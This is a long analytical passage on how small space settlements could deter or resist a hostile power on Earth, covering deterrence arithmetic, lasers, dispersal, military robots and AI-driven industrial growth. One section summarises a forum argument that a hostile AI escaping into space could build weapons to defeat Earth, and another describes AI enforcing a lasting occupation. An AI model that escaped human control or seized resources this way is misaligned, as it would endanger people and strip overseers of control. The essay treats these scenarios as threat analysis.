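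The essay's most extreme attacks, such as a moon moving at close to the speed of light, have little relevance to a dispute over a lunar town. It also admits that a network of telescopes connected to a powerful laser would probably defeat any fleet of spaceships. But identifying an attacker could be hard within the Solar System too, as the confusion over whose rocket stage hit the Moon in 2022 showed. Sabotage would be even harder to trace, because a cracked pipe or faulty software might be the result of an attack or of bad maintenance.

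If one power controlled every launch site, settlers would have few suspects after an attack. They would be more likely to retaliate against the wrong power if several rivals could reach them, and that mistake would give them a second enemy.

Anonymous attacks are also a poor way to coerce people, because a power that wants taxes or obedience has to identify itself to the settlers. It could still disable a settlement, perhaps to ruin a competitor, and deny responsibility.

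### Making an attack fail

Deterrence by denial has its own inequality. An attack pays only if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

If capturing a settlement would bring in $50 billion and an attempt has an even chance of success, the attempt is profitable on average as long as it costs less than $25 billion. Deep tunnels, separate compartments, and residents trained to defend them could cut the chance of success to 10%, which would lower the limit to $5 billion.

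A threat to resist invasion is much easier to believe than a threat to bomb Earth. An attacker has good reason to expect settlers to defend their own airlocks, since doing so isn't suicidal. Defenses such as tunnels also look less alarming from Earth because they can't destroy a city. They do less against an enemy who only wants to wreck the settlement, and nothing against a blockade unless the settlers also have stores and workshops.

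Dispersal helps against both capture and destruction. If the settlers spread their people and industry evenly among five towns, an enemy who captured one would gain only about a fifth of them and would still face the other four. But each town would need its own air and power supplies, and the extra cost might lead settlers to delay dispersing until it was too late.

Settlers could also threaten to destroy what the enemy came to take. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that Germany used for trade with Italy. Historians disagree about how much this helped to keep Germany out. A lunar town could prepare to wreck its mass driver or propellant plant without needing a weapon that could reach Earth. The threat would be less believable if the propellant plant also made the town's oxygen.

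### Trade, hostages and allies

Trade gives a power on Earth a reason not to destroy a settlement. If the settlement's exports bring that power $10 billion of profit a year, losing them permanently would cost it about $200 billion at an interest rate of 5%. But the same profits make the settlement more tempting to capture. Trade protects settlers best if the business depends on their cooperation. Cockell told Britt, in *Mutually Assured Destruction Will End Space War*, that workers who refused to tend the oxygen machines would have great political power without using violence. Residents could also refuse to work for a conqueror who needed their skills.

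Foreign residents would give some protection too. During the Cold War, the American, British and French troops in West Berlin couldn't have held the city against a Soviet attack, but killing them would probably have brought their countries into the war. A settlement with citizens from a dozen countries would have a similar safeguard, and a stronger one if some of them came from influential families in the hostile state. But holding visitors by force would anger the people on Earth whose help the settlers needed. The power on Earth could also threaten the settlers' relatives and savings.

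Allies on Earth could retaliate much sooner than the settlers, with weapons they already have. Korhonen argues that an aggressor has to worry about witnesses as well as victims, since other civilizations may decide that they will be attacked next. Neighbouring settlements and rival states might reason the same way, or they might decide that the fight did not concern them. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and a government would probably be even less willing to risk one of its cities for a town on Mars. It might instead impose sanctions or launch supply ships, which would be less risky and could still break a blockade.

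Rivalry between states on Earth gives settlers more bargaining power. A state might protect a lunar settlement to stop a competitor from taking it. Any fighting could then spread back to Earth. A Pentagon official told Perkovich that the most likely trigger for a nuclear war was the United States and China attacking each other's space equipment during a conventional war. That danger could make both sides cautious, though it doesn't guarantee peace. In 1839, Britain and other powers promised to uphold Belgium's neutrality. Germany still invaded in 1914, and although Britain went to war over it, most of Belgium was occupied for four years.

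If a single power controlled all of Earth, the settlers would have no foreign government to turn to. They would have to look for support inside the hostile state, perhaps from companies that wanted their exports or officials with relatives in the settlement.

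## What AI changes for attacker and settler

An attack on a settlement would normally need launch crews, soldiers and factory workers, some of whom might refuse to cooperate, especially if they had relatives in the settlement. Advanced AI would let a power on Earth act with far fewer people. It could also help an attacker deal with the distance from Earth and the difficulty of taking a habitat intact. Settlers could use the same technology to run a town with fewer workers and make goods they would otherwise import.

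### Decisions far from Earth

Remote control from Earth can work on the Moon, but light delay makes it too slow for quick decisions at Mars. Suppose settlers on Mars push a guided projectile off course an hour before impact, when the planet is at its farthest from Earth. News of the push takes 22 minutes to reach Earth and a new command takes another 22 to return, which leaves 16 minutes before impact. By the earlier formula for course corrections, the projectile then needs a correction 3.75 times as large as the original push. If onboard software reacted within a minute, the correction would be barely larger than the push.

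Steering of this kind doesn't require advanced AI. NASA's DART spacecraft guided itself for about the last four hours before it hit its asteroid in 2022. Advanced AI would matter more for judgements that officers make now, such as whether a town has really surrendered, or what to do when half the force fails to arrive. A fleet blockading Mars would often face such questions. Without AI that could answer them, it would have to carry people, along with their air and food, and propellant for the trip home.

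*AI policy for space*, a short essay, warns that two opposing AIs could misread each other's manoeuvres and start a fight before anyone on Earth knew. The warning fits Mars better than cislunar space, which the essay discusses, because people on Earth could often step in within seconds in cislunar space. The essay also says that a mining drone and a weapon may run on much the same software and look identical to an opponent.

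A power that wants to coerce settlers has another reason to be cautious. Its threat works only if it can call off the attack, and software that kept fighting after the settlers gave in might destroy the town the power wanted to control.

### Searching for hidden craft

Settlers who want to retaliate after an attack need to keep some weapons hidden, and AI could make that harder. Software can reveal an object too faint to see in any single picture by adding together many pictures of the same patch of sky, each shifted to follow a guess at the object's path. Adding 100 pictures reveals objects about ten times fainter, which roughly triples the distance at which a telescope can detect a small, dark craft. The search is difficult because the searcher doesn't know the craft's path, so the software has to try an enormous number of possible paths.

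Astronomers already use software to search old telescope images for asteroids. In 2024 the B612 Foundation, an American asteroid group, reported about 27,500 new candidates found this way. A similar search of pictures taken from lunar orbit might reveal fresh vehicle tracks or patches of warm ground above a buried launcher.

Settlers could use the same methods to look for incoming projectiles. But taking 100 pictures of every part of the sky requires many telescopes or a lot of time, and the power on Earth would have more of both. Software also can't recover light that no telescope recorded, so the Sun's glare would still hide some approaches.

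### Why robots make capture easier

A habitat is easy to destroy but hard for human troops to capture intact. Soldiers would have to fight in pressure suits without making holes in the walls, then rely on the same machines as the people they had conquered, and they would also want to come home. Each soldier would use about 6.4 kg of oxygen, water and packaged food a day, according to the NASA planning figures given earlier. Without recycling, 100 soldiers would need about 235 tonnes of supplies for a year on the Moon, and delivering those supplies would require starting with about 1,150 tonnes in low Earth orbit.

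A hundred 100 kg robots would weigh 10 tonnes. If their chargers, solar panels and spare parts weighed another 30 tonnes, which is only a guess, landing all 40 tonnes on the Moon would mean starting with about 200 tonnes in low Earth orbit. The robots wouldn't need air, food or a return trip, and they could wait in lunar orbit for months with most of their systems switched off.

An attacker's robots might not have to enter the settlement. If they held the radiators, the power supply and the oxygen plant, they would control everyone inside. If they did enter, they could, unlike the residents, keep working in a compartment that had lost its air.

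This would let an attacker threaten to occupy a settlement instead of destroying it. Settlers may doubt that a power would bomb a propellant plant it wants, but a threat to occupy the plant is easier to believe because the attacker would end up owning it. Occupation also serves some aims better than bombing does, such as collecting taxes or installing a governor.

Robots could also weaken the residents' bargaining power after a conquest. If robots could tend the oxygen machines, the kind of strike Cockell described would achieve much less, and a conqueror would have less reason to keep the residents alive. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly argues that governments on Earth have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that citizens would lose the influence this gives them if they were no longer needed in either role.

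AI could also help an occupation last a long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies in several places. The power could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Robot guards wouldn't get homesick or come to sympathise with the residents. This would work only if engineers could reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

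Settlers would still have some defences against robots. Landers have to brake, which makes them slower and easier targets than projectiles. Robots need electricity, so those that fail to capture a power supply may stop within hours. The settlers could also threaten to wreck the propellant plant before the robots reached it. But an attacker might avoid a landing by breaking into the settlement's computers and taking control of its doors, air and power.

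### Military robots in late 2026

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of what military robots can do. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, four times as many as in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Much of this work is carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) counted about 112,000 such missions between January and early September. Machines also do some of the fighting, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that they were holding more and more of the front line.

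Attacking with robots alone has gone less well. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Some of the robots carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were built to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Its account comes from the Russian side, so the details are uncertain. Axe thought the defeat would make little difference, since Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later assault of the same size could succeed.

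An attacker on the Moon couldn't accept losing robots as readily as Russia can in Ukraine. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), although the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count since 2022 is 3,213. By either count, the robots wear out or get destroyed quickly, but Russia can replace them by road. An attacker in space would have to launch and land each replacement, and those sent to Mars would usually take most of a year to arrive.

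On the other hand, settlers would lack the drones that stopped the 28 robots. Drones with propellers can't fly on the Moon, and the air on Mars is so thin that NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew there from 2021 to 2024, weighed only 1.8 kg. The settlers would have to rely on guns, obstacles and robots of their own.

Most of Ukraine's ground robots have wheels or tracks. A humanoid robot might be more useful inside a habitat, where the doors, ladders and tools fit human bodies. The American company Foundation has tested its Phantom humanoid in Ukraine, mainly for carrying supplies, and the robots could use weapons from 2027, according to *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (Népszava, 2026). Foundation also has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers (Tangermann, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, 2026). Amir, in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*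 (2026), expected simpler wheeled machines to remain the better buy for now. In April, the U.S. Space Force announced new strategies that aim to make the Department of the Air Force, to which it belongs, an "AI-first force" in air and space.

All of this is still far from capturing a settlement. Nobody has landed a robot force on another world, and NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of about 150 metres an hour. A robot soldier on the Moon would have to cope with abrasive dust, no air to cool its motors, and temperatures from about 120°C at noon to below -130°C at night. Inside the settlement, it would have to find its way through unfamiliar tunnels, overpower people without piercing the walls, and keep a complicated life-support system running. Human operators on Earth could help with the slower tasks on the Moon, but robots on Mars would have to do everything themselves. AI is improving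 so quickly that the software might be ready before the large landers such a force would need, which have yet to reach the Moon.

### Factories that build more factories

AI could also give an attacker far more weapons. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. The limit on growth would then be how quickly factories, mines and power plants could produce copies of themselves. The calculation uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that steelmakers need.

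Output could double about once a year without any new technology beyond the AI itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more detailed version of the calculation, gives doubling times of nine months to 1.2 years after allowing for building delays and costlier mining. If people consume part of the output, the range is 1.2 to 2.2 years. These estimates assume that a robot costs $30,000. Humanoid robots with the necessary skills cost far more today, but if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, output would take only about twice as long to double.

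Suppose a factory on Earth makes 20 projectiles in its first year and its output doubles every year. In the sixth year it makes 640, more than enough to saturate the 50-interceptor defence described earlier. The attacker would also need to expand production of rockets and propellant at the same rate.

Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, although robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The whole argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. In August 2026 Binder thought existing systems were not close to AGI, and wrote that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

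Binder concludes that a state with few people but automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without it. If so, a small settlement's lack of workers would matter much less, but the settlement would still start with very few machines.

### Smaller crews and local industry

AI could stand in for many of the specialists that a small town lacks, even during a blockade, if it ran on the settlement's own computers. The blockader could switch off an AI that ran in a data centre on Earth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a server with eight AI chips, drawing about 12 kilowatts, could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The server would use slightly more power than one resident did in the earlier example about radiators. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on a comparison with the human brain whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

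Robots could do much of the physical work on about 1 kilowatt each, and they don't need farms. They might reduce the minimum population below Salotti's estimate of 110, which is for a settlement without robots or computers. But a town that relied on robots would also need imported chips, whereas Salotti's settlers could make most of what they used.

AI could improve the settlement's defences as well. Software could monitor telescope images day and night, distinguish decoys from real projectiles and launch interceptors without a large crew. Robots could replace damaged radiators under fire, when going outside would be too dangerous for people. The settlers also have an advantage over commanders on Earth because they are close enough to overrule their machines at once.

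Local industry would help settlers most. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled how a small set of machines on the Moon could grow into an industry that makes everything it needs. Modern machines from Earth would build cruder ones from lunar material, and each later generation would make better machines, rapidly repeating industrial history since the 1700s. In the slower version of the model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots.

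Computer chips are the hardest thing for a settlement to make because they require heavy, complicated equipment, so Metzger and colleagues would import them at first. But in their model the industry needs exponentially more chips as it grows, and within a few decades launching enough of them becomes too expensive, even though each one is tiny. If a settlement never became able to make everything it needed, the power on Earth would therefore gain more influence over it as the settlement grew richer.

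The plan would also leave settlers dependent on Earth at first, which is a weakness if they expect trouble with it. People on Earth would operate the early machines by remote control, which is possible because the signal delay to the Moon is short. Software would gradually take over, and only then could the industry spread to the asteroid belt, where remote control is impractical. Until software took over, a hostile government could stop much of the work by sending the operators home.

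The results also depend on how fast the printers and robots work. The metal and plastic printers available at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour, and at that speed each generation would take up to ten years to build the next. If the robots worked at a third of the expected speed, the mass landed from Earth would rise from 41 to about 83 tonnes. The study didn't estimate the cost of developing the technology.

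Lunar industry is still at the stage of arranging deliveries. Osmonbekov reported that in November 2026, NASA chose eight companies to compete for contracts worth up to $10 billion to carry equipment to the Moon. NASA also hired other companies to work on generating and transmitting power there.

### Catching up with Earth's industry

Suppose a settlement has one millionth of Earth's industry. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, so a millionth is 20 megawatts, twice what 1,000 residents used in the earlier example. To catch up, the settlement needs about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If Earth is growing too, the time required is

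years to parity = 20 / (settlement's doublings per year − Earth's doublings per year)

The last row of the table uses the growth rate that Metzger and colleagues assume for a mature lunar industry, a tripling every year.

| Settlement's industry doubles every | Earth's industry doubles every | Time until they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no growth | 20 years |
| 1 year | 25 years | about 21 years |
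| 1 year | 2 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | never |
| 7.6 months | 1 year | about 34 years |

Exponential growth helps the settlers catch up only if they grow faster than Earth, and the machines that would let them double every year would presumably work on Earth too.

Waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth. After about 13 more doublings of its power use, Earth would use as much power as it receives from the Sun, and the heat would become a serious problem well before then. Settlers could keep growing, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. But a military power on Earth could expand into space as well. If it landed a set of machines ten times as heavy as the settlers' own, and both grew at the same rate, it would be more than three doublings ahead from the start.

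Growth might also depend on size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. It uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then k times current output, so an economy a millionth the size of Earth's grows a millionth as fast. A settlement that followed this formula on its own would fall further and further behind.

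Forethought's main objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all others is that latecomers can copy the leader's technology. Settlers could copy designs by radio in minutes, though they would still have to build the machines. Trade would help too, because trading partners grow together as one large economy. A hostile power would try to block both the copying and the trade. RAND describes a similar disagreement about whether rivals would gradually erode an early lead in AGI or the leader could make it permanent.

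### AI in space against AI on Earth

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a hostile AI that escaped into space could defeat Earth. The argument requires that several rival superintelligent AIs exist, that the defensive ones obey people who don't effectively colonize space, that a hostile one escapes Earth, and that it can use what it finds in space to build a decisive weapon, such as a laser beam wider than Earth or a diverted asteroid. The post concludes that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the resources they leave unused.

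A commenter replied that an AI on Earth would probably win early on, because a giant laser in space would be thin and fragile, and a cheap projectile might bring it down. The commenter thought the balance would shift toward space only later, because far more energy is available there than on Earth. Someone replying to the comment accepted this but said it didn't change the argument, since an AI could gather its resources farther out.

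The commenter's point seems right for anything built near Earth, but a projectile would take more than a year to reach the asteroid belt by a slow route, and a powerful laser could probably destroy it on the way. The argument also depends heavily on its second condition, that nobody on Earth expands into space. Its conclusion is worrying for peaceful settlers because a government that accepted it would have a reason to take control of the Moon and the asteroids before anyone else could use them, whatever the settlers intended.

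*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts a large advantage for whoever starts first in space. It considers a company or state that builds a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, and uses their power to build more. In its model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who noticed a $500 million project after those four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The builder might hide the collectors by keeping their thin edges towards Earth or by working on the far side of the Sun, but the post estimates only about a 20% chance that this would work, and even then not for long.

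Commenters doubted that such a lead would appear. One argued that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every power with the technology would start growing at once. Another thought growth on Earth alone might decide the contest before space mattered. A third said that developing the machinery would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme and would be hard to keep secret.

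A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Settlers facing a hostile power on Earth could expect both an attack and an embargo. They would also have trouble hiding their growth. After ten doublings, the settlement in the example would use about 20 gigawatts and need some 50 square kilometres of radiators at room temperature, while its industry would be only a thousandth the size of Earth's today.

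## How the balance changes with distance

An army usually gets weaker as it moves away from home, because it has to spend more of its effort on transport. In his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*, the economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form,

strength on arrival = strength at home − (loss per km × distance)

Suppose a country with a strength of 100 attacks one with a strength of 20, and the attacker's army loses one unit of strength every 100 km. If the target is 5,000 km away, the army arrives with a strength of 50 and should win. At 9,000 km, it arrives with a strength of 10 and should lose. Buhaug explained in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (2010) that a defender weaker than the arriving force should give in without violence, so battles are most likely where the two sides are about equal.

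An attacker loses less strength over distance if it bases forces closer to the target. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), Boulding thought the United States would gain more from stationing troops in Europe than from adding to its total forces. Keeping weapons in lunar orbit would similarly help an attacker against a settlement there. Boulding later wrote that aircraft and missiles were making distance less important, and cheap reusable rockets might do the same in space.

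The model assumes that defenders get their strength from home. But settlers who import their spare parts from Earth depend on the attacker's planet for supplies, so distance weakens them too.

### Distance in propellant and time

*The furthest, the weakest* (Logistics in War, 2018) points out that the cost of transport is what matters in Boulding's theory. In space, that cost depends far more on delta-v than on kilometres, so the rocket equation replaces Boulding's fixed loss per kilometre.

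Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, cites a rule of thumb that attackers need three times as many soldiers as defenders. A power on Earth might therefore send 3,000 robots to capture a settlement with 1,000 defenders. With the same weights and proportion of equipment as in the earlier example, the robots and their equipment would weigh 1,200 tonnes. The table uses the landing costs worked out earlier and leaves out tanks, engines and heat shields.

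| Target | Closest distance to Earth | Share of starting mass that lands | Starting mass in low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 0.4 million km | 20% | about 5,900 tonnes |
| Mars | about 56 million km | 31% | about 3,800 tonnes |
| Ceres | about 265 million km | 7% | about 17,000 tonnes |

By this measure Mars is nearer than the Moon, thanks to its atmosphere.

Mars takes much longer to reach than the Moon, and launch windows to it are 26 months apart. In that time, a ship that could refuel and make a round trip to the Moon every two weeks could land 56 cargoes there, but only one on Mars. An attacker whose first landing on the Moon went badly could send more robots within days, while a force on Mars would have to win with what it brought or hold out until the next window.

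Demarest and his co-authors also distinguish two other kinds of distance. Cost distance is the time and money needed to move people and supplies. They recall discussing in their office how an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, Afghanistan, might have cost taxpayers about $130, and a Taliban fighter's perhaps $10. Risk distance is how far a force can go before it becomes imprudent to continue. They reckon that most of the world's land is too far, in this sense, for the United States to send an armoured brigade uninvited. The obstacles include politics as well as terrain.

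A fleet bound for Mars can't turn back partway, as an army on Earth often can, because it would need far more propellant to return than it normally carries. Its commanders have to judge the risk before it leaves, using information that may be most of a year old when the fighting starts.

### How far a laser can reach

Lasers need no propellant and arrive at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning. But even a perfect beam spreads out as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is

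spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

A laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a 10 m mirror makes a spot 47 m in radius at the Moon and 6.8 km in radius at Mars when it is closest to Earth. The table shows the average intensity within the spot for a one-gigawatt beam. For comparison, sunlight delivers about 1.4 kW/m² at the Moon and 0.6 kW/m² at Mars.

| Target, at its closest | Spot radius, 10 m mirror | Intensity, 10 m mirror | Intensity, 1 km mirror |
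|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 47 m | about 140 kW/m² | about 1.4 million kW/m² |
| Mars | 6.8 km | about 7 W/m² | about 70 kW/m² |
| Ceres | 32 km | about 0.3 W/m² | about 3 kW/m² |

At the Moon, the beam from the smaller mirror is about 100 times as bright as sunlight. A dark, thin panel that radiated heat from both sides would reach nearly 800°C, hot enough to melt aluminium. If its surface reflected nine-tenths of the laser light but still radiated heat well, it would stay at about 320°C. On Mars, the same beam would add about 1% to the sunlight.

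Intensity grows with the square of the mirror's diameter. A mirror 100 m wide would deliver about 700 W/m² to Mars, slightly more than the Sun does. A mirror about 1.5 km wide would be as dangerous there as the 10 m mirror is at the Moon. The largest telescope mirror under construction, in Chile, is 39 m wide. An attacker could combine many smaller mirrors, but would have to keep them aligned to within a fraction of a micrometre.

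A gigawatt laser would also be easy to find. If it turned half its electricity into light, it would need about 6 km² of solar panels and more than 1 km² of room-temperature radiators. These would be as fragile as the settlers' own. Lasers on the ground would avoid some of these problems, but the air would blur the beam and clouds would block it.

Settlers would have simpler protection in some places. One side of the Moon always faces away from Earth, so a laser near Earth could never hit a town there. On the near side, a few metres of soil would protect people from the laser's heat, but their radiators and solar panels would still be exposed.

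Distance also favours settlers who use lasers for defence. They can wait until a projectile is close, while the attacker has to fire across the whole distance. At 1,000 km, a one-megawatt laser with a perfect 10 m mirror delivers about 150 times the intensity that the attacker's one-gigawatt laser delivers to the Moon. A projectile moving at 2.5 km/s would take almost seven minutes to cover that 1,000 km, which might be long enough for the laser to ruin the projectile's sensors or push it off course. An attacker could still send more projectiles than the laser had time to disable or deflect.

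### One town or a hundred habitats

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the far future, considers distance a form of protection. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that a missile might take months to reach people on Mars, who could use that time to move away. He thought defence would have the advantage if people spread out far enough, but that lasers, missiles and debris would be a terrible danger in Earth orbit, where everything is close together and moving fast.

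A town on the Moon, on Mars or inside a large asteroid can't move, although its residents might leave. The lunar town is the easiest of the three to watch, threaten and resupply. The Martian town is out of range of modest lasers, but an invasion force needs relatively little propellant to land there. A single settlement on Ceres is the hardest to invade, but its position is predictable years ahead, and one successful attack could destroy it.

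Free-floating habitats can move using little propellant. A million-tonne habitat could change its speed by 1 cm/s with less than 3 tonnes, and if it did so months before an unguided projectile arrived, the projectile would miss by a wide margin. A 10-tonne guided projectile could match the change with about 27 grams of propellant if it could detect the habitat, which it probably could because every inhabited place gives off heat. Sandberg's point about moving away therefore holds mainly for weapons that can't steer.

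Spreading out protects people more reliably. Suppose 100,000 settlers live in 100 habitats, and each projectile has a 90% chance of destroying its target. An attacker who sends one projectile to each habitat has almost no chance of destroying them all. Sending two to each would raise the chance to 37%, and sending three to each, or 300 in total, would raise it to 90%. If everyone lived in one equally fragile habitat, a single projectile would have the same 90% chance of destroying it.

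A hundred habitats spread evenly through the asteroid belt, between 2.2 and 3.2 AU from the Sun, would be about 60 million km from their nearest neighbours, farther than Earth is from Mars at its closest. No single base could threaten all of them at short range.

A surprise attack on all the habitats would also be hard to arrange. The essay *Colder Wars* lists four conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War. The attacker could strike everywhere at once, each strike was devastating, nobody could block it, and the victim had too little notice to retaliate. Weapons in lunar orbit might meet all four conditions against a single town. But habitats on different sides of the Sun have different launch windows. An attacker using low-energy routes would have to spread its launches over more than a year, or their arrivals over a similar period. It could avoid this by using faster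 routes, which take much more energy, or by placing weapons near each habitat in advance.

Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* similarly argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defence, because an enemy can't disable the network by destroying a few. Operators can also launch replacements from Earth. Settlers would find it much harder to replace a destroyed habitat, and they couldn't replace the thousand people who lived in it.

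Dispersed habitats would each need their own life support, and they would be too far apart to help each other in an attack. A ship covering 60 million km at 1 km/s would take about two years to reach the next habitat. Neighbours also drift apart, because a habitat at 2.2 AU circles the Sun in a little over three years and one at 3.2 AU takes almost six. An attacker who only wanted obedience could therefore defeat one habitat and wait for the others to give in.

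### Outrunning a pursuer

People who wanted to escape a power on Earth for good could leave the Solar System altogether. Cockell summarises an argument by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a chapter called *Outrunning the Law*, that anyone who leaves early enough at a fraction of the speed of light will eventually be impossible to catch. The maths is simple if both sides travel at constant speeds:

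distance at capture = head start × v × u / (u − v)

Here v is the fugitives' speed and u the pursuers', both as fractions of the speed of light. The head start is in years and the distance in light years. If the fugitives leave 50 years early at 10% of the speed of light, pursuers at 20% catch them after 10 light years. Pursuers at 11% need 55 light years. When both sides travel close to the speed of light, better engines hardly help the pursuers. Fugitives at 99% with the same head start could travel almost 5,500 light years before pursuers at 99.9% caught up.

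The formula applies only while the fugitives keep going. If they settle near a star, pursuers can follow them there. But the fugitives would have had decades to build defences, and pursuers who wanted to capture them would have to brake. If the fugitives' machines could double their industry every year, a ten-year lead would let it grow about a thousandfold.

An escape like this is far beyond the means of any early settlement. A 1,000-tonne ship at 10% of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in eight or nine months, and it would still need more than 40 years to reach the nearest star. Stopping there would take more energy unless the ship could brake against the thin gas between stars or the light of the star ahead.

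Cockell adds that the possibility of escape might provoke tyrants, or whole civilizations, to begin colonizing space first. A government that feared permanently losing control of its people would have the strongest reason to act before the first ship left, when it could still easily stop people from leaving.

### A war between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines war at an extreme distance, between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each side is a civilization that uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has invented nearly everything physics allows, but neither can travel faster than light. Millidge concludes that defence has a strong advantage, meaning that an attacker would need far more resources than the defender.

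Lasers would be the most efficient weapon between galaxies. Their beams would arrive without warning and destroy anything in a predictable place, such as a planet or a ring of power stations around a star. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. A habitat that changed course at random during those five million years could be almost anywhere. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a related essay, gives the total delay as 2d years for an attacker d light years away. For an attack from Earth, the delay is under three seconds for the Moon and at most 44 minutes for Mars.

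Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light could look for targets as they approached. But over 2.5 million light years, a projectile at 90% of the speed of light would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders could make it miss without destroying it, by blinding it with lasers and pushing it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching it.

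An invasion fleet would do worst. It would have to slow down, which uses a lot of fuel and, with rockets, means pointing a bright exhaust at the defenders, which could warn them of the attack. It would then have to fight against a galaxy's industry while millions of light years from its own.

Millidge advises defenders to leave their stars, live in billions of moving habitats, and keep hidden reserves and weapons for retaliation. Attacking the habitats would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". In most wars, an attacker would then lose more than it could gain, though an enemy driven by hatred might fight anyway.

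### Testing Millidge's argument

The essay's laser optics are wrong. Millidge suggests that mirrors or arrays thousands of kilometres across could focus a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. By the formula for spot radius, a one-micrometre beam needs an aperture of about 0.6 AU, or 96 million km, to make a spot 300 km in radius at that distance. An aperture of 3,000 km would make a spot almost 10 million km in radius. The same physics limits telescopes, and there the essay gives a reasonable figure of 100 AU for a group that could see details 1 km across in Andromeda.

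*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, also points out the error but overcorrects. It gives the required aperture as 100 to 1,000 AU, which would produce a spot with a radius of only about 2 km or less.

The mistake doesn't change the essay's conclusion much, because planets would be doomed either way. A civilization that had surrounded its stars with power stations could presumably build an array 0.6 AU across. Even with the 3,000 km aperture, the 10^35-watt beam that Millidge imagines would take only about 40 minutes to deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart. (A tight beam would take about a millisecond, although the essay gives 10 microseconds.)

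Scattered habitats would be much safer. Suppose it takes one gigajoule per square metre to wreck a habitat, enough to boil away a few centimetres of aluminium. The attacker would then need about 200 million years to sweep the whole disc of our galaxy, seen face-on, using its entire 10^35 watts. The width of the beam would not affect the total time, because a wider beam covers more space at once but has to stay in each place longer.

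The critique also objects that deflecting projectiles would take a lot of energy, estimating about 10^20 joules to push a million-tonne projectile aside an hour before impact. Even if that is right, a projectile of that mass carries about a million times as much energy at 90% of light speed, so the defender still has a large advantage.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal. The critique calls the result circular for this reason, but that goes too far, because an attacker could in principle still have the advantage over an equal opponent. The assumption does leave out what matters most to settlers, which is how large their enemy's lead in resources is. Even if defence takes fewer resources than attack, it protects them only if that lead is smaller than the defender's advantage.

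Suppose stopping an attack costs a thousandth as much as launching it. Two equal galaxies would then be very safe, but a settlement with a millionth of Earth's industry, as in the earlier example, would not. If the power on Earth spent 1% of its output on the war, the settlers would have to spend ten times their entire output to stop the attack.

Early settlers would also fail to meet the essay's other conditions. They would live in a few easily found places and would have only partly learned to make their machines. Wiblin, who presented the argument in a 2026 video, said that defence has the advantage only for a mature, spread-out and paranoid civilization, and that "we are emphatically not that". He included Mars among the predictable places where people would remain vulnerable.

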